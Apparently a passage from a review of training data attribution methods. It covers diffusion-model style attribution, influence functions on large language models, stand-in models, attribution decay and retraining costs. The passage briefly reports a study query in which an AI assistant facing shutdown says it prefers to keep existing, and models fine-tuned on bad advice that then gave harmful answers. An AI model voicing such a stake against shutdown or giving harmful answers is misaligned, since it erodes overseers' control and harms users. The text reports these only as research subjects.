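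| Method | CIFAR-10 | Hours | UnlearnCanvas | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7 | 2.0 | 45.6 | 8.9 |
| DAS | 71.6 | 35.4 | – | – |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2 | under 0.1 | 33.8 | under 0.1 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9 | 30.5 | – | – |
| TRAK | 11.8 | 31.0 | – | – |
| AbU | – | – | 4.7 | 158.6 |
| Chance | 10.0 | – | 6.3 | – |
| Comparison models | – | 207.8 | – | 46.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the comparison models were trained from scratch, each without one class. GUDA's lead over DAS is just over 20 of 2,048 pictures, so its clear advantage is speed. Both methods' rankings of all ten classes agreed only weakly with those from the comparison models, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

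The ground truth is uncertain. Murata and colleagues also computed it from the same comparison models using a more direct estimate of the likelihood instead of the bound, and the two versions agreed on the top class for only 68 per cent of the pictures. GUDA's 72.7 per cent is therefore about as high as the agreement between the two versions. Against the more direct estimate, GUDA scored 64.5 per cent and DAS 63.9.

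The UnlearnCanvas experiment compared a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on all 60 styles with 16 models that were each fine-tuned without one style. It used 320 pictures generated from prompts that described a style without naming it. GUDA beat CLIP by 12 percentage points, a larger gap than chance in the choice of pictures would explain. The other 44 styles received no scores, so the "most influential" style is only the most influential of the 16 that were tested.

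AbU's failure should not count heavily against it, because it was designed to rank individual images, and Murata and colleagues scored only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style and added up the scores. The failure suggests that adding up image scores is a poor substitute for removing a group of images.

### What a shared checkpoint hides

All the UnlearnCanvas models started from the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on a huge collection of web images. That collection very probably included cubist paintings and cartoons. Leaving Cubism out of the fine-tuning data removes 400 pictures, but the model keeps whatever it learned about Cubism in pretraining.

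Suppose the loss on a cubist picture is 0.100 after fine-tuning on all 60 styles and 0.102 after fine-tuning without Cubism. If pretraining had also included no cubist pictures, the loss would be 0.150. Comparing the two fine-tuned models attributes a loss reduction of 0.002 to Cubism, although cubist pictures in pretraining and fine-tuning together reduced the loss by 0.050. A style that pretraining covered poorly could receive a higher score just because the model learned more of it during fine-tuning.

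As with fine-tuned language models, the shared starting point also makes agreement easier. But it may also lower GUDA's agreement with the comparison model, because teaching a model to treat cubist prompts as prompts for another style can suppress what it learned about Cubism in pretraining, which the comparison model keeps. Retraining Stable Diffusion itself without the style would show how much these effects matter, but nobody has done this for this test.

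### An artist's share in a commercial model

The experiments with added images suggest that if an illustrator had 300 pictures in a commercial model's training set, a similarity search might find some of them for an output in the illustrator's style. But even when researchers had just tuned a model on an artist's paintings, CLIP with the extra layer placed only 25 to 32 per cent of the Artchive paintings in its top ten. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model did not use someone's work. A successful search shows only that the output resembles the illustrator's pictures, so the illustrator would need other evidence that the output depended on them.

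The MSCOCO experiments provide such evidence, but only for groups of photographs that an algorithm chose to fit one query, and these are unlikely to belong to one person. The same share of LAION-400M, 0.42 per cent, would be about 1.7 million images, so the result cannot be applied to a few hundred pictures. Each picture's influence may also shrink as the training set grows.

The quantity GUDA estimates is closest to the illustrator's question, because it is the effect of removing everything in a chosen group. However, its evidence for text-to-image models covers additions to a pretrained model, and its groups are broad styles. Two illustrators with nearly the same style could also both score close to zero, like the two web pages that state the same fact. Murata and colleagues note that group scores need not add up, so a payment scheme would need a separate rule for dividing what several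 artists contributed jointly.

None of the three designs supports the claim that a particular artist accounts for, say, 3 per cent of a commercial model's output, or the claim that an artist with a low score contributed nothing. Outsiders could not run AbU or GUDA on a closed model, because both need its parameters and training data. The developer could measure a large picture agency's contribution by retraining the model without the agency's catalogue. Removing a single illustrator's work would probably make too small a difference to distinguish from the effect of a new random seed.

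## Large language models studied without retraining

Researchers can calculate attribution scores for a model that is too large to retrain, but they cannot check the scores by retraining it without the top-ranked documents. Researchers studying language models with 7 to 52 billion parameters have instead tested the attribution method on smaller models, read the top-ranked documents, averaged scores over large groups of text, or used unlearning in place of retraining.

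### An accuracy check on the smallest model

Grosse and colleagues calculated EK-FAC scores for four Anthropic research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They checked the scores' accuracy only on the smallest model and on small networks for regression and image classification. As ground truth they used the proximal Bregman response, which describes a small change near the trained parameters, not the result of retraining. On 500 random training examples, EK-FAC matched this response about as well as a much slower standard method did, and better than gradient similarity did.

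This supports the curvature approximation at 810 million parameters. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers had to simplify it further by splitting each layer's matrices into independent blocks. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) later tested such simplifications on GPT-2. With four blocks and compressed query gradients, the scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with those from full EK-FAC. Both studies also treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores omit any influence that passes through changes in those layers.

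### Which documents receive a score

Grosse and colleagues first used a version of BM25 to select the 10,000 passages that best matched the words of each query, which avoided calculating a gradient for every document in the pretraining corpus. This filter excludes any influential passage that uses different words from the query. It also makes queries hard to compare, because their top-ranked passages can differ just because the filter kept different passages for each.

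They also scored an unfiltered sample of at least 10 million passages. They calculated each passage's gradient once and compared it with the compressed gradients of many queries held in memory. From the distribution of the scores, they estimated that, for most queries, a sample of about 5 million unfiltered passages would contain ten as influential as the ten most influential passages selected by the filter.

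Sampling avoids the bias towards shared words but can miss the most influential documents. Suppose ten pages taught the model an obscure fact, and the sample covers 1 per cent of the corpus. The chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The top-ranked document in a sample may therefore be far less influential than the top-ranked one in the whole corpus.

### More abstract matches in larger models

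In one query, an AI assistant that is about to be shut down says it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes in queries about programming, mathematics and translation.

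Nobody had checked the accuracy of the scores on the model that produced the sensible matches. The shutdown query was one of five used to check accuracy on the smallest model, where the top passages made little sense. A ranking can therefore look wrong even when the method approximates its target reasonably well, so sensible-looking rankings also need separate confirmation. The check also used random training examples, so it gives little information about the few top-ranked passages.

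Those few passages explain only part of an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues estimate that adding another copy of a passage with a score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

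### Sensitivity to word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this with invented facts, for example that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote different versions of a training sentence and calculated the score each would have received.

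Rewording had little effect as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency did not lower it any further, so the remaining score came from the name alone. Order also mattered for translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one training passage scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, which is close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

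The researchers changed one feature at a time, so this is stronger evidence about what affects the scores than a list of top passages. But they did not train a model on the sentences. Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through changes that influence functions do not capture. Fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each version would show whether word order matters as much in training as it does in the scores.

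### What reading the top documents can reveal

Reading the top-ranked documents can expose a badly broken method. Grosse and colleagues ran a test with six queries that contained famous passages, such as part of the Gettysburg Address. For every query, the most influential training passages included the exact text. This test would probably have revealed a serious programming error, but a simple word search would also have passed it.

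A reader is less likely to notice when a document looks relevant but had no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a high score may come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the relevant one. A reader may also reject documents that did matter. In the grammar experiments, removing sentences that seemed unrelated lowered accuracy.

The selection of passages can make a method look better than it is. Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages often seemed irrelevant when almost all their influence came from a handful of tokens. They left such passages out of most of their examples, although they did not know whether the scores were wrong or reflected real influence. They also asked paid readers to assess only the top passages for seven queries, and the readers found most of them relevant. Mixing in random passages on the same subjects, without telling the readers which were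 which, would have shown how easily people find a connection.

### Factual questions and mathematics

Ruis and colleagues compared different types of question to make rankings easier to interpret. They studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents sampled from throughout pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. The query included all the steps the model had written.

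The researchers then looked for the correct answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The top documents for mathematics more often showed how to solve such problems. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not retrieving stored answers.

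The factual percentages do not measure how often the method succeeds. An answer could be missing from the top 500 because no document in the sample stated it. Each model also got half of the factual questions wrong, and a document with the right answer would not necessarily have supported a wrong one. The drop from 55 to 30 per cent isn't evidence that the method works worse on larger models, because only 16 questions were the same and the larger model's questions were more obscure.

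The contrast with mathematics is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. Outside the top 500 documents, a search of part of the sample found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a full answer for only one, so full answers were scarce to begin with. Comparing intermediate steps with factual answers is fairer. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents found with an intermediate step ranked in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 35 of the 73 found with a factual answer. The difference is still substantial, although the researchers had searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest, which inflates both shares.

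### Control questions and a retraining test

If a model applies the same procedure to several questions, the same documents should influence all of its answers. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between each pair of questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. For slope questions on the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32. To test whether similar wording explained this correlation, they added control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" This question needs no calculation, and its average correlation with the slope questions was 0.05.

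On the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions had a higher correlation than any slope question had with a question of another kind. The same was true of only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations, so Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations there mainly to superficial similarities. Reading the top documents would probably not have revealed this problem. Code was overrepresented among the most influential documents for both the mathematics questions and the control questions, so its high rank does not show that models learn to reason from code.

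Correlations between questions cannot show that the documents affected the model, because all the scores for one model share the same approximations. To test for an effect, Ruis and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuned again with five seeds and measured performance on the 50 questions or passages used as queries. DROP and RACE are collections of reading-comprehension questions. The 7-billion-parameter model in this test was an older Cohere model.

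| Model and fine-tuning data | Examples removed | Measure | Random removal | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 300 of 4,656 | Perplexity | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7 billion parameters, DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | Accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7 billion parameters, RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy the most in each row, though its lead over gradient similarity on DROP was small and disappeared when 1,000 examples were removed. The test shows that scores based on the probability of an answer can also identify examples that affect accuracy. However, it covers a few thousand fine-tuning examples, while the study's main claims are about pretraining.

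For 36 questions that both Command R models answered, the average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, where the two answers were identical. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on very different documents, but errors in the scores could produce the same result. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain the result for the slope questions, because some pairs of these questions had correlations of around 0.9 within one model. However, errors specific to each model could raise those correlations and still leave the two models' scores unrelated.

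### Averaging over groups of text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. They sorted the corpus into 576 groups by topic and format (24 of each) and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group. Because they judged the TrackStar scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, they averaged the scores within each group for four multiple-choice benchmarks.

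If each document's score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average over m documents has an error of

σ / √m

Averaging over 10,000 documents reduces independent errors to a hundredth of their original size, so an error 50 times as large as the true difference between two groups would shrink to half that difference. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the documents share. If a method overrates short dialogues because their layout resembles the query's, the average for a group of short dialogues will be too high no matter how many it includes.

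SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, had a different pattern of influential groups from the other three benchmarks. The patterns for those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.22 with the pattern for SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social reasoning draws on different text. But the other three benchmarks consist of exam-style questions on science, technology and the social sciences, so their similarity may partly reflect question style.

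The group with the highest score for SocialIQA combined literature as a topic with customer support as a format. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean across groups for SocialIQA, but below the mean for the other three benchmarks. When the researchers weighted the scores by whether the model had answered correctly, the result for ARC-Challenge, a science question benchmark, changed from −1.92 to +6.0, while the result for SocialIQA remained strongly positive. Averaging can therefore give a stable number whose sign depends on how the researchers defined the measurement.

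### Unlearning with random controls

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring groups mattered by using unlearning to make the model forget them. For comparison, they made it forget random groups from the same topics. They did this for all 24 topics, with three seeds each. The table shows the median extra accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the model forgot the high-scoring groups rather than the random ones.

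| Benchmark | Extra loss | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed the test on one of the four benchmarks. On SocialIQA, 1.60 points is about 160 of 10,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring groups did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. The intervals may also be too narrow, because three runs on the same topic are not fully independent.

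Unlearning any text can damage a model, so the experiment needs random controls. They rule out general damage and damage from losing a topic as explanations for the SocialIQA result, but they don't rule out an effect of format. If the high-scoring groups contained more dialogue than the controls, unlearning them could make the model worse at questions about conversations in general.

Unlearning can also affect text beyond its target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared the effects of unlearning on the text that a model was supposed to forget with its effects on closely related text. Two methods were fairly precise when the target came from fine-tuning. When the target was spread throughout pretraining, as the abilities in Matlin and colleagues' experiment presumably are, the same methods affected the related text much more. A drop in accuracy after unlearning may therefore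 come partly from unlearning related documents that the attribution method did not select.

Checking gradient-based scores with unlearning is also somewhat circular, as is checking them with the tail-patch score. A simple unlearning step moves the parameters along a document's gradient, so unlearning a high-scoring document should affect the finished model whether or not the model originally learned from it. The scores and the unlearning results can still disagree, as the ARC-Challenge result shows, because unlearning takes many steps and the gradients change as the parameters move.

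Unlearning and retraining can also give different results for redundant data, such as two web pages that state the same fact. Unlearning one page may erase the fact, whereas a model retrained without that page would still train on the other. Unlearning is therefore better for showing that a finished model depends on certain content than for showing what the model would have lacked if a particular source had been left out of training.

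### Attribution inside AI companies

In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) examined the obstacles to using attribution on the largest commercial models and judged the computation expensive but feasible for a large developer. Storing a compressed gradient of 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion training sequences would take about a petabyte, at one byte per number. Matlin and colleagues' project used about 37,000 processor hours, even though its sample covered less than half a per cent of the documents in the corpus.

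Cheng and colleagues were more concerned about accuracy, because compressing the gradients makes the scores less accurate and they knew of no scalable way to measure this loss of accuracy on a very large model. In mid-2024, they estimated that it would take two to five years to show that attribution was efficient and accurate at that scale.

Leading developers do not publish their training data, which is another obstacle for outsiders. Cheng and colleagues list competition, licences, privacy and the risk of lawsuits as reasons. The studies of Anthropic's and Cohere's models both depended on data that other researchers cannot obtain. Cheng and colleagues expected most developers to use attribution privately to improve their models, since internal research needs fewer queries and reveals nothing about the data. If they were right, published studies are a poor guide to how much companies use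 attribution.

Commercial assistants also go through further training after pretraining, and none of the three studies scored the data from those later stages. Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from a fine-tuned model and the document gradients from the base model, as did Matlin and colleagues. This method assumes that fine-tuning changed little that affects the scores. Many of Grosse and colleagues' queries were answers from an assistant larger than any of the four models they analysed. They describe their results as evidence about how a response became possible before fine-tuning, so the results do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response.

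## Evidence on whether small-scale results carry over

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, either because the large model depends on different training data or because a method that scores the data accurately for a small model scores it badly for a large one. Either can happen without the other. If both models learned a fact from the same ten pages, a method could still miss those pages on the large model because it has to compress the large model's gradients more. A method could also be equally accurate on both models and return different rankings because the models learned from different documents.

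### Small and large models trained on the same text

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects language models of different sizes in the same way. They trained models from scratch on ten collections of text. Six were each sampled from a single source, such as books, Wikipedia or a general web mixture. Automatic methods selected the other four, including one made up of the texts expected to hurt performance most. The models ranged from 37 million to 760 million parameters, and the smallest took about 1/370 as much compute to train as the largest.

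The researchers compared the small and large models' losses across the ten collections on each of six test sets. The losses were highly correlated on four test sets, even for the smallest models, but less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions with short factual answers. On HellaSwag, the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, but their loss still rose and fell with that of the large models.

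Ten collections are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the true relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.9 from ten points has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. The differences between the collections are also much larger than most changes that attribution has to detect. A model trained only on software documentation will probably be worse at predicting stories than one trained on books, whatever its size. When Khaddaj and colleagues looked at individual test items instead of averages, the large and small models still agreed on most HellaSwag items but agreed less well on SQuAD, which is more like tracing a single factual answer.

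They also used small models to choose data for a large one. They computed TRAK scores with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, and used each set of scores to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model from a pool of 160 billion tokens. All the selections clearly beat random choice on the two target tasks, SQuAD and LAMBADA. But the advantage began to shrink when the smaller model's training compute was about a quarter of the large model's, a much narrower range than the factor of 370 over which average losses agreed.

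### Scores from a stand-in model

Outsiders who know a model's training data but cannot inspect its internals could take the same approach by training a stand-in on that data and using its attribution scores. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with TRAK in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They took scores from various stand-ins and calculated how well those scores predicted the behavior of 50 retrained copies of the target model. The table shows some of their results.

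| Target | Stand-in | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | GPT-2 design with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | The same design | 1 | 0.458 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| ResNet-9 (pictures) | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
| | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
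| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |

Cutting the text model's size by a third, or the music model's by about half, made attribution only slightly worse. Larger stand-ins did no better than one with the target's own design. A wider ResNet-9 matched it, while the nine-layer Music Transformer and ResNet-18 did considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stand-in's design matters more than its size. They also found that training stand-ins to copy the target's outputs made the outputs more similar but hardly changed the LDS, so two models can behave alike without giving the same attribution scores.

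Another of their results makes the stand-ins' success less impressive. Scores from the original GPT-2, before fine-tuning on the data, had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Much of what TRAK measured in this setting must therefore be a general relationship between texts that many language models share. A small stand-in can capture that relationship without showing what a particular model learned.

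Khaddaj and colleagues found even smaller declines with image classifiers. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when TRAK used models up to 1,000 times smaller than the target. They point out that 0.21 is already a low score, and that a better attribution method's score might fall more with a small model.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on OLMo, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,900 examples of bad advice, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then scored the examples, removed some and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each filter.

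A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad career advice gave harmful answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. Scores from one model also helped to filter the data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. Broadly the same examples came out as harmful across models, but the most influential examples differed.

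Small models are good guides to how replacing a whole corpus will affect larger models, and useful but imperfect guides for filtering fine-tuning data. There is much less evidence for single documents in pretraining, and Ruis and colleagues' average correlation of 0.02 between the scores for two Command R models is discouraging. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes the transfer of influence estimates between model sizes as validated, which is a broader claim than this evidence supports.

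### Accuracy as models and datasets grow

To find out whether a method stays accurate as scale increases, researchers have to repeat the same retraining test at several sizes. Dagli and colleagues did this with the nanochat models, and LoGra's LDS stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 while the models grew almost fivefold and their training data almost sevenfold. This is mildly reassuring, but the score started so low that it had little room to fall. Other studies run a method on larger models than they test by retraining, as Li and colleagues did when they ran LoRIF on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

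Larger datasets cause a separate problem, because each example affects the model less. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) raises this problem for removal tests on fine-tuned models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The noise from random seeds may not shrink at the same rate. If a document's effect falls to a tenth while the noise stays the same, researchers need 100 times as many runs to measure the effect equally well.

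The order of the examples can change too. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that an example's contribution falls predictably as the dataset grows, but at a rate that differs between examples. Suppose that with n training examples the contribution is

c / n^α

where c and α depend on the example. Let α be 1 for example A and 0.8 for example B, and let A contribute four times as much as B in a dataset of 1,000. With a million examples the two contribute about equally, and with a billion B contributes four times as much as A. A ranking that is exactly right for the small dataset would then be wrong for the large one.

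### Switching off the parts that saw an image

Dai and Gifford studied this decline in diffusion models. They needed to know how a generated image would change if each training image were removed in turn, which normally requires retraining the model once per image. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) introduced a method that avoids this retraining, and *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) applied it on a larger scale.

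The researchers built diffusion ensembles, each made up of several diffusion models trained independently on different parts of the data. At every step of generating a picture, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove an image, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it. The remaining models never trained on the image, so it no longer has any influence on the ensemble's output.

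The assignment of images to models ensures that the others stay represented. With four models and two models per image, there are six possible patterns:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no | yes |
| F | no | no | yes | yes |

Switching off models 1 and 2 removes image A, but every other image was used to train model 3, model 4 or both. This works for any number of models, because if two different patterns have the same number of "yes" entries, neither can contain the other. The number of possible patterns grows very quickly as models are added. With twenty models and each image assigned to ten of them, there are 184,756 patterns, more than the 162,770 images in the largest dataset that Dai and Gifford used.

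For a generated picture y, let y₋ᵢ be the picture that the ensemble draws from the same starting noise without training unit i. A unit can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius of y is

the largest value of d(y, y₋ᵢ) over all units i

where d is a distance between pictures. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference.

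### Smaller effects in larger datasets

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections and measured the radius of 25 to 100 pictures from each. The average radius fell as the dataset grew, approximately following a power law, a decline they call attribution decay. Dataset size explained 85 per cent of the variance (on logarithmic scales) when they measured distance in pixels and 59 per cent when they measured it with a version of CLIP. The decline in the maximum is more convincing because a larger dataset has more units to remove, and so more chances of an unusually large change.

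The radius might fall as the dataset grows because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so the share removed stayed at about 1 per cent. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell when they trained on each image equally often, and when the models took text prompts or class labels as input.

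There is less evidence about artists, because only two ensembles treated each artist's works as a unit. They seem to be the ones trained on 1,336 and 50,000 artworks. These artworks apparently came from different collections, so the type of picture may explain some of the difference between the two ensembles.

A small radius still means some change. Dai and Gifford looked for completely unaffected pictures using an ensemble trained on pure black-and-white digits, which make exact matches possible. They found 14 among 3,731 generated digits, or 0.4 per cent. Their claim that outputs are often unattributable therefore depends on treating small changes as no change.

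They also tested attribution by similarity, which assigns a generated picture to the training image closest to it. If that image were responsible, removing it from the training data should make the generated picture closest to a different image. Suppose the closest image stays the same in 60 per cent of cases when the researchers remove it, and in 80 per cent when they remove an unrelated image. They would then estimate that 60/80, or 75 per cent, of attributions are false. The estimated share of false attributions rose with dataset size. The test did not include gradient methods, so it does not show whether those also become less reliable.

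### Ensembles and ordinary models

The conclusions apply to commercial image generators only if ordinary diffusion models respond to missing data as ensembles do. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary models on the same datasets as the ensembles and compared picture quality using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The distances for the two kinds of model rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. Ensembles did worse on small datasets, where their pictures were blurrier, but improved relative to ordinary models as the datasets grew.

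Models that produce images of similar quality may still depend differently on their training data. For example, averaging several models could dilute the influence of an image that one of them had memorised. Switching off the models that saw one image also changes the influence of other images. In the table above, half of the models have seen image F, but after image A is removed, both remaining models have seen it. This side effect should increase the measured changes, so it cannot explain why they are small in large datasets. It could explain part of the decline as datasets grow, because models trained on more data are probably more alike, so losing some of them matters less.

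The best answer to these doubts is a test without ensembles, in which Dai and Gifford trained ordinary models on datasets of 256 and 1,024 MNIST images. They trained one model on each full dataset and 1,280 more, each with one image left out. The radius fell here too, and it also fell on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. Attribution decay is therefore not just a product of the ensemble design. But ordinary retraining has confirmed it only up to about a thousand small greyscale images. The largest ensemble used 160 times as many, and commercial models may use around a billion.

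### Responsibility without a measurable effect

Dai and Gifford argue that if removing an artist's work leaves a picture unchanged, the picture cannot be attributed to that artist. In *When AI art has no author* (MIT, 2026), Gifford extends this argument to the legal question of whether a model's outputs are derivative works. But the argument fails when data is redundant. If two web pages state the same fact, removing one may have no effect because the other remains, which does not show that the removed page had no responsibility for the output.

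Dai and Gifford, too, explain the decay by redundancy. They suggest that a large dataset repeats the important features many times, and that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. On this view, the model still depends on the images as a group.

For a well-known artist, the redundant images may exist only because of the artist. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai told Yavuz that a model trained without Hockney's works could still draw something like it if the data contained parodies or other traces of the painting. Removing Hockney's files would leave those parodies in the dataset, but they would not exist if Hockney had never painted. The ensemble experiments test only the effect of removing files, which is relevant to whether a developer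 needed a licence for them but shows little about what the artist contributed.

The decay concerns averages, and Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large models occasionally produce near copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. They also limit their claim to removing one unit at a time, so it is compatible with the tests on MSCOCO, in which removing 500 photographs chosen for one picture noticeably changed that picture. The decay also does not show that attribution methods become inaccurate, because a method that gave every image a score near zero would be right. But it does mean that success at finding influential groups is not evidence about individual images or artists in a large dataset.

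Dai and Gifford say it is an open question whether the decay also occurs in large language models. They think it likely, because they trace the decay to redundancy in the data and not to the type of model.

### The cost of the missing test

The obvious way to find out how well attribution works on a large language model would be to repeat the LDS test on it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, with each token counted once per pass over the data. A small test could fine-tune GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, for three passes over random halves of WikiText-2. The full training set has 4,656 sequences of 512 tokens, or 2.38 million tokens, so each half has 1.19 million. A large test could train a model with 8 billion parameters for one pass over half of 160 billion tokens, the size of the C4 corpus in Chang and colleagues' study.

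| | GPT-2 | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 8 billion |
| Tokens processed per run | 3.58 million | 80 billion |
| Operations per run | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| Operations for 100 runs | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| Time on one H100 processor | 11 minutes | 30 years |

The times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The large test takes 1.4 million times as much compute because it uses 64 times as many parameters and about 22,000 times as many tokens. With two passes over the data, as in Chang and colleagues' training, the ratio would be 2.9 million.

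The 100 retrainings would take 30 years on one processor, or about 11 days on 1,000, so a large AI company could run this test on an eight-billion-parameter model. It would be harder to justify as a routine check, because the retrainings would take far more compute than the scores they are meant to check. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring 160 billion tokens with TRAK on a model of this size takes 2.75 × 10²² operations, and the retrainings would take 14 times as many. For a model with ten times as many parameters and 100 times as many tokens, the retrainings would take 1,000 times as long, or about 30 years on 1,000 processors.

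### Differences other than size

Even if a test succeeded at eight billion parameters, experiments would still differ from the training of commercial models in other ways, including the number of passes over the data. The GPT-2 test makes three passes, and Dai and colleagues scheduled 40 for their models of grammar, while a pretraining run may use most documents only once, as Sindlinger and colleagues' runs did. None of the retraining tests on language models described here varied only the number of passes and measured how the accuracy of the scores changed.

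Commercial models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can strengthen or suppress what the model learned in an earlier one. Retraining tests usually change the data in only one stage, as Paulo and colleagues did with fine-tuning data, so these tests do not measure how the stages interact.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and trains on them according to a reward, makes even the target harder to define. Removing one prompt changes the model, which then writes different answers to later prompts, so the rest of the training data changes too. Dagli and colleagues leave extending STRIDE to this kind of training as an open problem.

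Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, adds a step between source and output. If a teacher model learned a fact from a web page and then wrote it into a student's training data, removing the page from the student's data would have no effect. Attribution on the student could at best find the teacher's text. The hidden-preference experiments in *GhostBusters* cover the step from the teacher's answers to the student, but not the data that shaped the teacher.

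Finally, outsiders often do not know what a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the training data even when the model is closed. For an experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* assumes that the model was pretrained partly on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For each of 500 generated texts, the researchers ranked 99,642 OpenWebText sequences and checked the top-ranked one with a tail-patch score, which can be high even for text that the model never saw in training.
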